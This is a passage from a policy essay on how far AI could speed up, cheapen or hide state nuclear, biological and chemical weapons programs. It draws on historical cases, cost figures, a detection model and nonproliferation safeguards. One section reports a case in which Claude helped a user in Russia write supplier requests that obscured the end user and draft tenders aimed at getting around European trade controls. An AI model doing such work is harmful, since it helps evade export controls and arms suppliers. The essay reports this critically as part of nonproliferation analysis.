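| Failed runs with living organisms | Automated laboratories that record and repeat each step | Drug companies move unfamiliar processes to new sites and succeed within a few runs |
| Wasted precursors and slow plant start-up | Simulation and automatic control | New chemical plants reach full output months earlier than similar older ones |
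| Test flights for a new missile | Better simulation and printed engine parts | New rocket companies reach orbit after fewer failed launches |
| Making and maintaining centrifuges | Printed parts and maintenance robots | Enrichment companies add capacity well ahead of schedule with fewer staff |

These signs would show that a limit can move, not that a particular government has moved it. A state under sanctions might wait years for machines that a drug company can order right away. Companies can also finish projects early for other reasons, such as more money or easier permits, so a pattern across many projects would be much better evidence than one early finish.

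Playground's two robot forecasts for November 2027 are far enough apart that results should soon show which is closer. Even under the higher forecast, robots would fail one time in ten. A carmaker can have a worker pick up a dropped part, but a laboratory handling a lethal virus would need a far more reliable robot before its staff could leave the room.

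## Time, cost and scale when the material limits remain

If robots and better machines don't arrive in time, a state will have to work with the plants, laboratories and supplies it can already get. It could still finish sooner, spend less or end up with more weapons by using them better. How much it could gain depends on where earlier programs lost time and money, which is best documented for nuclear weapons.

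### Why later nuclear programs took longer

In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) compares every dedicated nuclear weapons project since the Second World War began. He calls a project dedicated if the country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb, which excludes tentative research and diplomatic bluffs. He counts the years to the first big explosion or, for Israel and Pakistan, to the first weapons that apparently worked without a test.

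| Project began | Projects | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The later projects took longer and failed more often than the earlier ones, even though most of the original scientific secrets had come out by then and smugglers were selling some of the technology. This suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle, and it gives reason to doubt that AI would speed up programs simply by supplying information.

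Hymans doubts that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains much of the slowdown, because its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown started. He blames poor management of the later projects. In the early projects, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, scientists largely controlled their own work. Most later projects belonged to states with weak institutions, whose rulers tried to get results through threats and rewards. The more these rulers wanted the bomb, the more they interfered. Officials learned to avoid attention and blame each other.

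In a follow-up essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans argues that China fits the pattern even though it was poor, isolated and in turmoil. The head of the Chinese project, General Nie Rongzhen, put expertise ahead of political loyalty, and China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. India, which had inherited a fairly strong civil service, needed ten years.

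An average of only three successes is unreliable, however. South Africa had a device and the uranium for it within nine years, so the other two, Pakistan and North Korea, must have averaged more than 20. Hymans also admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and an analyst who already knows that a program failed will usually find bad management somewhere. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation for Iraq and Libya, that neither ruler made the bomb his top priority, could account for some of the same failures. Hymans thinks such explanations confuse cause and effect, because leaders lose interest when a program is going badly, but 17 cases are too few to show which view is right.

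Hymans's skepticism about Iran has held up fairly well. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and later ones moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015. Iran had no bomb by any of those dates. But it may never have decided to finish a weapon, and it has since enriched uranium well beyond the 20% it had reached when Hymans was writing.

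### Building, rework and politics

A program can lose time because plants take long to build and run, because people make mistakes and have to redo the work, or because politicians get in the way. Good advice clearly helps with the mistakes, but it does much less to speed up construction and operation or to prevent political interference. Few sources separate these three causes of delay, but those on South Africa come close.

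According to the dates in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), South Africa's weapon designers were ready well before the country had enough highly enriched uranium for a device. South Africa started building its enrichment plant in 1971. The first stages began operating in late 1974, and the whole plant was running in March 1977. By November 1979 it had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one device. The designers had finished one device in 1977 and another in 1978, which could not be used until its uranium was ready. An AI system that made the design work instantaneous would not have produced a usable device any sooner.

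Better advice could have saved time at the plant, however. David Albright's 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security describes years of trial and error there, and losses that kept output below the intended level. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the time lost to errors. A generous guess is that perfect advice would have halved both the 28 months or so between the first stages and the full plant, and the 32 months that the full plant took to supply the first device. That would have saved 30 months out of eight to nine years, or roughly 30%. The true figure is probably lower, because installing equipment must have taken up much of the first period.

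South Africa also had one large technical failure, a chemical reaction that shut down its enrichment plant in August 1979. The plant produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. An uninterrupted supply could have brought the first deliverable weapon forward by 11 months at most, because the factory that was to build it only opened in May 1981 and finished it in April 1982. The lost output had a larger effect on the size of the arsenal. At the later rate of one weapon about every 18 months, 23 months of lost production amounted to slightly more than one weapon.

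In Iraq the errors and the politics are much harder to separate. Hymans recounts that in 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, the rotor, the part that spins, cracked on its first test.

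Obeidi already knew that the schedule was impossible, although the failure appeared to be technical. With a career to protect, he didn't dare tell Kamel, who might have learned it from an AI model. But Kamel had ignored even the one-year estimate. He also made scientists repeat work that others had finished, and demanded changes of method that made earlier work useless. Programs with the most avoidable rework may often be the least able to act on advice.

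Hymans's account also casts doubt on Davis and Kay's estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having the material for a bomb. He reports that the IAEA concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have built a first bomb from its own material in 1994 at the earliest, and he thinks even that date is too early.

There are a few other clues to what outside expertise is worth:

- Iran's centrifuge program received blueprints and components from abroad. When Iran confirmed in early 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, the work had been going on for more than 15 years, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.
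- Some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear effort by as much as five to ten years, Nuclear Engineering International reports. That is hard to square with the first Soviet bomb, which came only four years after the war and used plutonium rather than uranium from centrifuges. The Germans also built and tested machines themselves, which an AI adviser cannot do.
- At Stepnogorsk, help from the weapon's original designers might have saved about two of the five years if it had come at the start.

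These cases suggest that advice could save a well-run program a year or two, perhaps more in biology, and leave most of the schedule in place.

AI could also weaken export controls without helping a state to buy anything. In a commentary on Kemp's work, Peter Jenkins writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. He adds that Kemp still sees some value in controls, partly because they force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time troubleshooting. If much of the delay comes from troubleshooting, an AI system that is good at troubleshooting would shorten the delay, even if the state still couldn't import any of the controlled parts.

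Saving a few years may also decide whether a program in an unstable country finishes at all. China tested its bomb three years ahead of its original date of 1967 and two years before the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao's campaign against officials and experts sent scientists from the country's nuclear submarine project to work on farms. Hymans argues that if the bomb project had kept to its original date, China would probably still not have had a bomb ten years after the upheaval began.

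### People or plant

AI could make a program cheaper by replacing staff or preventing waste. How much it saves depends on what the program spends its money on.

The United States has the most complete accounts. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices. About 86% went to delivery systems, defenses against attack, and targeting and controlling the weapons. Making plutonium, enriched uranium and other nuclear materials cost $165.5 billion from 1948 on, about 3% of the total. NTI puts developing, testing and building the warheads at 7% of a total that includes future cleanup costs. Warheads remain a small share of spending. Peace Economy Project's *Nuclear Brief 2025* (2025) lists $471 billion in current American modernization projects, of which about $48 billion is for warheads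 and the rest is for bombers, missiles and submarines.

The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent about 80% of its money on plants for fissile material. A first bomb and a large arsenal therefore have different main expenses, but in both cases most of the money goes to physical things. These accounts don't separate labor from plant and equipment, though. Much of a missile's price is wages for the people who design and assemble it, so AI that replaced engineers could cut spending that the budget lists as hardware. The published totals don't show how large that saving would be.

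South Africa's weapons factory shows how cheap the specialized staff can be. In the early 1980s it employed about 100 people, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, and only 20 of them built the devices. Its annual budget was about $2.9 million at the 1994 exchange rate, rising to between $5.9 million and $7.4 million by the end of the decade. If AI had halved even the largest of those budgets, South Africa would have saved less than $4 million a year. The enrichment plant, which was a separate expense, determined when South Africa would have a weapon.

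Bajema and Zarka's judgment that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost of a nuclear program fits these figures, although they offer none of their own. It is most convincing for a state that wants dozens of weapons and missiles to carry them, and less so for a very small program. Kemp thought a basic centrifuge plant might cost as little as $20 million. If it needed 50 staff at $50,000 a year each for five years, wages would add $12.5 million, nearly two-fifths of the combined total, so saving on staff would matter more. It would also matter more for a state whose civilian industry has already paid for the plant.

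Waste may be a bigger expense than either. Hymans says Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium, while Davis and Kay put the commitment at $5 billion to $10 billion. Either figure is many times the price of Kemp's basic plant. The comparison favors Kemp's figure, which assumes a working plant, but it suggests that Iraq lost most of its money to duplicated work, abandoned methods and unreliable suppliers. AI could reduce such waste if a program's managers were willing to hear about it.

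It isn't clear that cheaper programs would mean more nuclear states. Hymans found that average income per person at the start of each project was $3,773 in states that built the bomb and $5,520 in states that failed, in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences. Some of that gap is probably because failures were more common later, when the world was richer, and because two of the failures were oil producers. Even so, a lack of money does not seem to be the usual reason for failure. If Allison and Herzog are right that AI could lead governments to reconsider whether to build a bomb, that effect could be larger than any effect on their budgets.

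Staff and failed batches probably account for more of the cost of a biological program than of a nuclear one, because a biological program needs no enrichment plant and can use equipment that drug and vaccine companies also buy. That probably gives AI more room to cut costs. Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams among the economic forces drawing AI into biological and chemical work. No published source seems to break down the budget of a biological weapons program, so the size of the saving is a guess. Containment laboratories and trials would remain expensive.

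### How many weapons a stock allows

For nuclear weapons, the basic relation is simple:

number of weapons = usable material / material in each weapon

A state can raise this number by changing either term on the right, but not by thinking harder about delivery or strategy. Usable material is what remains after processing losses, and the amount in each weapon depends on the designers' skill. Suppose a stock would be enough for 20 weapons without losses, but the state loses 20% of it and makes 16. If it cuts the loss to 5%, it makes 19. If the loss stays at 20% but each weapon needs a quarter less material, it makes 21.

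This is why experts dispute the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is a single figure for each material regardless of the designers' skill. Some physicists outside the agency have long argued that the figures are too high, because capable designers could manage with less. A less skilled program might need more. Any estimate of how many bombs a stock such as Iran's could produce therefore assumes a level of skill in the people who would build them.

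South Africa again shows how much design can matter. Preliminary estimates suggested that the uranium for its seven planned weapons would have been enough for 14 of a more advanced type. But the engineers might not have been able to meet their own standards of reliability without a full nuclear test, and when the government ended the program, a decision on building the advanced type was still ten years away. AI might have shortened the design work considerably, but it could not have carried out the test. A government with lower standards might have gone ahead without one.

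A state's stock of fissile material limits how many weapons it can build, and the state may fall short of that limit. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies estimated that North Korea had built one or two weapons, based on its plutonium and the assumption that the remaining steps were easy. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, largely fizzled, and Hymans writes that the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. AI advice might help such a state get closer to its limit, which would look to outsiders like a larger arsenal from the same amount of plutonium.

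With enough plants and time, material stops limiting the number of weapons. After the Korean War began, the United States decided on a huge expansion of production. In 1953 alone it committed almost as much money as the whole Manhattan Project had cost, even though officials knew that the new material would arrive too late for that war. The arsenal grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961, and by 1964 the country had so much highly enriched uranium that it stopped making more. Once material is plentiful, the number of usable weapons depends on bombers, missiles and submarines, so a state with material for 30 warheads but only 12 missiles can launch only 12.

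The stock of a biological agent limits the harm only if the agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the scale of a contagious outbreak depends little on AI help with production. Precursor supply does limit chemical arsenals, but in a state with a large chemical industry, military demand will probably limit the arsenal first. Demand may also be falling. Bajema and Zarka see biological programs, like chemical ones, moving from mass casualties on the battlefield toward assassination and economic disruption, which take far less material.

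### The dimensions against the limits

In the table, "bound" means AI can improve little while the material limit is unchanged, "partly bound" means it can make a useful improvement, and "free" means the limit hardly restricts that dimension. The entries are judgments for a state with competent staff but no large stock or spare plant.

| Material limit | Time | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | **Partly bound:** fewer faults speed up a plant, but builders still have to build it | **Bound:** plants cost far more than the staff AI could replace, except perhaps in very small programs | **Partly bound:** the stock sets a maximum, which better design can raise |
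| Growing and handling pathogens | **Partly bound:** AI can prevent failed batches, but growth and trials take time | **Partly bound:** staff and failures probably cost a lot, but containment is still expensive | **Free** for contagious agents, which multiply after release; **partly bound** for others |
| Precursors | **Partly bound:** start-up can go faster, but deliveries may not | **Partly bound:** less waste means fewer purchases | **Bound:** every tonne of agent needs its own precursors |
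| Delivery systems | **Partly bound:** analysis between tests gets shorter, but each missile takes as long to build | **Bound:** most of the cost is in building and operating the systems | **Bound:** each additional missile or aircraft has to come from a factory or a seller |

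## Concealment when the material limits remain

A state can get better at hiding a weapons program without obtaining more material. Outsiders discover a program through signs such as large buildings, emissions, suspicious purchases, tests and employees who talk. AI could make some of these signs rarer or easier to explain away.

### Signs of matter and signs of conduct

Some signs of a weapons program are physical. A reactor gives off heat, a missile launch is visible from far away, and imported equipment has to cross a border. A program can't remove these signs by improving its paperwork. Other signs come from what people do, including what they order and in whose name, what they publish, whom they hire and what they tell inspectors. AI is likely to affect these signs first because they consist largely of words and records. A purchase leaves both kinds of sign, since the goods are physical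 and the order is paperwork.

How much each kind matters depends on the weapon. The table draws on the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress.

| Program | Easier for outsiders to notice | Harder to notice or interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Production of fissile material, nuclear tests | Deployment of a few weapons |
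| Chemical | Tests of munitions, traces of agent if inspectors can take samples | Production in plants that could also make civilian chemicals |
| Biological | Field tests, preparation of equipment for spreading an agent | Research, which looks the same as work on vaccines |
| Ballistic missiles | Flight tests | Individual missiles |

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to let inspectors check their nuclear material, so a secret enrichment plant in one of them is strong evidence of a weapons program. A chemical plant is much weaker evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one, and that being able to make a chemical agent doesn't show whether a government intends to.

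Biological programs are even harder to recognize, because almost all their equipment has civilian uses. In 1993 few developing countries had a laboratory or vaccine plant that could hide such a program, which gave outsiders an advantage. Biotechnology has since spread to many more countries, so an unexplained fermenter attracts less attention.

### Why enrichment is easier to see than weaponization

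Outsiders have their best chance of finding a nuclear program when it is producing fissile material, but they can still miss it, as they missed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment before 1991. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten state programs, notes that enrichment plants can be more compact than reactors and produce fewer detectable emissions, while satellites may detect a reactor's cooling towers or the heat it discharges. The change from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges made enrichment less visible and cheaper.

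Emissions are also less useful in practice than in principle. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a review of the technology, nobody had yet deployed a robust system for finding secret nuclear work from traces in the environment. The reasons included high costs, detector limits and uncertainty about signal strength.

Weaponization leaves even fewer signs. Designing a bomb, machining its parts and working with explosives mostly happen in buildings where satellites cannot detect them, according to *Weaponization*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' account of North Korea's program. A full nuclear test would probably reveal the program, but a state can build a simple bomb without one, as South Africa did.

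Inspectors have long concentrated on fissile material because acquiring it is the stage outsiders are most likely to notice. A state that already has enough has passed that stage, which is part of the concern about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. AI could speed up the remaining design work, but much of that work was already invisible to outsiders.

Grape and colleagues found few real surprises among the ten programs, because suspicion usually came before confirmation. But other governments can suspect a program without knowing where a plant is or how soon it will be ready. When a dissident group revealed two secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, construction of the enrichment plant at one of them was already well advanced. The comparison of known programs also leaves out any that nobody has discovered.

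### A race between hiding and finding

In their model of this race, Allison and Herzog give one score to the technology that helps a state evade detection and another to the technology that helps outsiders detect it. Their index is the difference:

index = evasion capability − detection capability

In 2025, the starting year, evasion has a score of 20 and detection has 50, so the index is −30. Evasion then follows a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and levels off at a ceiling:

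evasion after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23 for slow AI progress, 0.33 for medium and 1.19 for fast. At these rates, a technology's capability doubles about every 36, 25 and 7 months, respectively, before the ceiling slows its growth. The ceiling of 120 stands for the material limits.

Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. After the discovery of Iraq's program, for example, inspectors gained broader powers in countries that accept them. In the basic version, detection rises to 55 in the third year and 59 in the seventh.

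Another equation converts the index into the chance that outsiders detect an attempt to build a bomb in secret:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

An earlier equation in the article has the wrong sign and would make detection more likely as evasion improved. In the corrected form, outsiders' chance of detecting an attempt never falls below 10%, however far the evasion score exceeds the detection score. The chance changes very quickly when the scores are close, falling from 98% when evasion is ten points behind to 55% when the scores are equal and 12% when evasion is ten points ahead.

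Allison and Herzog also need to estimate how often states start secret programs. They assume that about ten countries have the necessary knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle, and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of starting one. This gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years.

Readers can reproduce the main results with a short multiplication. Outsiders catch nearly every attempt until evasion overtakes detection, and miss about 90% afterward. With fast AI progress, evasion overtakes detection after about 1.1 years and stays ahead for the remaining 8.9 years of the ten-year period. At 0.05 attempts per year, the expected number of undetected attempts is therefore about 8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.40.

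| AI progress | When evasion overtakes detection | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With opportunism | With better detection | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | After 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | After 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fast | After 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 undetected attempts in the decade means a 33% chance of at least one. With opportunism, up to four times as many states try once hiding looks easy. This has no effect when AI progress is slow, but it raises the chance of at least one undetected attempt to 76% when progress is fast.

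The version with better detection has three larger upgrades, in the first, third and sixth years, which take the detection score to 82. It also makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the index. With slow AI progress, the upgrades keep detection ahead for the whole decade. With medium progress, evasion takes the lead almost three years later than it would without them, but with fast progress the delay is only about four months. The upgrades still help when fast progress combines with opportunism, because fewer states try when evasion's lead is smaller.

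### What the ceiling does in the model

The model represents material limits as a ceiling of 120 on the evasion score, but this ceiling hardly restrains evasion. An evasion score ten points above the detection score is enough to bring detection close to its minimum, and the detection score never rises above 59 in the basic version or 82 with the upgrades. The evasion score can therefore gain that lead while still well below the ceiling.

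Under the same equations, lowering the ceiling from 120 to 80 would reduce the number of undetected attempts with fast AI progress only from 0.40 to 0.39. Lowering it to 45, below even the starting score for detection, would reduce the number to less than 0.01. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings only between 100 and 140. The 15% increase they report for the higher ceiling must come from versions with opportunism, in which a bigger lead attracts more attempts, because the basic model without opportunism can never produce more than 0.45.

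The ceiling and the detection score are both assumptions, and neither has a measurable unit, so the model can't show whether the need for material keeps a program visible. If a secret program still requires a reactor or an enrichment plant that outsiders can reliably find, the ceiling belongs below the detection score. If the plant can be as small as Kemp's cafeteria-sized example, the ceiling may belong above it. Allison and Herzog say they meant the index to organize thinking about the race, not to predict its outcome.

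The rate of attempts is also uncertain. To check their figure, Allison and Herzog counted the secret programs that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that remain secret. They also treat each attempt as facing detection only once, although a real program has to stay hidden for years. If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding a program each year, a ten-year program has a 35% chance of never being found. If AI cuts the program to 6.4 years, as in the earlier example of Amdahl's formula, that chance rises to 51%. A shorter program would therefore be more likely to stay secret even if it were no harder to detect in any given year.

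### Paperwork for a Moscow design bureau

The best public evidence on AI and concealed purchasing comes from Anthropic's September 2026 document on misuse. A user in Russia, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to help buy goods with civilian and military uses. These included German-made magnetic sensors, material for solar cells in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. The likely customers were the Russian government and its defense industry. Anthropic reports no connection to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

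Claude helped the user look for suppliers and intermediaries, and wrote price requests in three languages. The requests obscured who would eventually use the goods. Claude also drafted tender documents and briefings for the user's director, some of which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Claude and browser automation software collected prices and kept the records up to date. A tender could involve about 40 items. Anthropic judged that the system had fully automated work that would otherwise have occupied a procurement clerk.

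Nearly all of this help concerned how the user went about buying goods. AI made it easier to approach many sellers in fluent language with a consistent story. But somebody still had to make, sell and ship the goods, and the requests that obscured the end user also specified delivery to Russia. The user described one order as already shipped, but Anthropic does not say how much of what the user wanted arrived.

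How much such a system would help a state weapons program depends on what the program needs to buy. If hundreds of companies sell a part, the program can send out many plausible requests and wait for a careless seller. Better letters will not help much if only three companies make the part and all of them know their customers. More requests also leave more records, and a seller who becomes suspicious can report one.

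Anthropic found the case difficult to detect because each request, such as one for a price or for help with a tender, was something any company might need. The requests looked suspicious only when investigators put them together. Export control officials usually cannot do this when the sellers are in several countries.

Automated paperwork could also reduce the number of people who know about a program. As an invented example, suppose each informed employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling outsiders. The chance that nobody talks during a ten-year program is then 14% with 200 such employees and 37% with 100. A program with a large plant would gain less than this example suggests, because AI can replace clerks more easily than the technicians who run the plant.

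### Legitimate research as cover

A program can also operate openly if its work has a believable peaceful purpose. Grape and colleagues list Sweden, North Korea, Iraq and Iran as states that tried to use civilian nuclear energy to mask military programs. This cover works only while the scale of the work fits the explanation. In their view, Iran's cover became less believable because Iran expanded enrichment without building power reactors that could use the uranium, although Iran says its program is peaceful.

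Biological weapons work is easier to conceal because the research often doesn't reveal its aim. Biopreparat, an officially civilian Soviet organization, took advantage of this by not telling most of its researchers the real purpose of their work. According to Anthropic, Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and later moved to the United States, described scientists who learned that purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

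Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the most important decisions, which the political and military leadership made. A foreign visitor could have questioned most of the staff and received honest but misleading answers.

The Soviet leadership decided on the new program in about 1972, but the West got its first detailed account of it only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Zilinskas notes in an earlier article that Pasechnik's name and story did not become public until 1994. Other defectors followed Pasechnik, and some scientists who had stayed in Russia later wrote about their work. The documents from the time are still secret, so most of what outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked on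 it.

The Soviet Union managed this kind of cover without AI, but AI could make it more convincing by helping a laboratory produce grant applications, papers and progress reports that explain its work in medical terms. AI could also make it easier to keep secrets within the program, because a small inner group could use it to combine results from teams that don't know what the others are doing. No public case shows a state doing this, and the group would still need trusted people to carry out the experiments that only a weapon requires.

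AI use can also expose what a scientist is trying to keep vague. In the toxin research, one of the five biological cases from Anthropic's records, the researcher told Claude to leave the identity of the toxins unclear in progress reports. Readers of the reports may have learned little, but Anthropic could see more. Anthropic argues that AI providers will increasingly notice threats that governments cannot. That doesn't apply to models that a government runs itself.

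A biological program also becomes harder to disguise as it approaches a usable weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment thought field tests and the preparation of dispersal equipment would probably be easier to detect than production, although a program could present some of this work as pesticide research. A biological program is therefore most visible near the end, later than a nuclear program, which is most visible when it makes its material. The office also suggested that excessive secrecy could indicate hostile intent, though a company protecting a new drug may be just as secretive.

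### AI for inspectors and intelligence services

Inspectors and intelligence services have AI too. In 2025, the IAEA collected more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and nearly 1,000 samples, and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). People cannot review all the footage from that many cameras with equal care.

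AI can greatly reduce how much inspectors have to examine. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes software that the European Commission's scientists developed with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectors. The software picks out the periods in surveillance footage when something relevant may have happened. In one six-month period, it cut the events inspectors had to review from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing it across the EU.

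That is a 98% reduction, and the Joint Research Centre says the software still finds everything that matters. The Centre built the software, so an outside test would be better evidence. The cameras are also at sites that governments have declared. The software makes it harder to divert material from a known plant, but it can help find a secret one only by giving inspectors more time to look elsewhere.

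To look for secret sites, the IAEA compares what governments declare with other information. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* reports that the agency already uses AI to analyze satellite images and scientific publications for this work. National intelligence services can also draw on reconnaissance aircraft, chemical and radiation detectors, intercepted messages, agents and defectors, according to the National Academies. Allison and Herzog write that these services also use software to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. Software that can compare all the sales may flag a procurement network even if no single seller noticed anything suspicious.

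Secret weapons programs are hard to detect mainly because they are rare. Suppose software screens a million shipments, ten of which are for a secret program. If it flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, investigators receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real cases. That is far better than checking a million shipments by hand, but somebody still has to investigate each alarm. AI could also add false alarms by producing fake documents or altered satellite images, a risk noted in the Oak Ridge work.

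Inspectors have to be more careful with AI than weapons programs do, because a false accusation could destroy their agency's credibility and worsen a crisis, while a program that tries a poor idea loses some time. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, concludes that AI already saves work in sorting public information and reviewing footage. It rules out letting AI replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. The IAEA also acknowledges that AI could help with enrichment and reprocessing, so it expects both inspectors and the programs they look for to use AI.

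The IAEA also needs money and permission to use what it has. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, its list of priorities for outside funding, includes AI tools for analysis. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software may go unused for years while agencies test it and governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets. They estimate that when AI progress is fast, introducing an improvement two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement does.

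Even excellent software needs data to analyze, and governments can refuse inspectors access. In June 2026, the IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr but no other site, according to *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an AFP report published by Space War. A diplomat said satellite images had shown no activity at key nuclear sites since the war began in February. Such images can't show whether engineers are designing a weapon in an office elsewhere, or how much enriched uranium is still in the tunnels at Isfahan.
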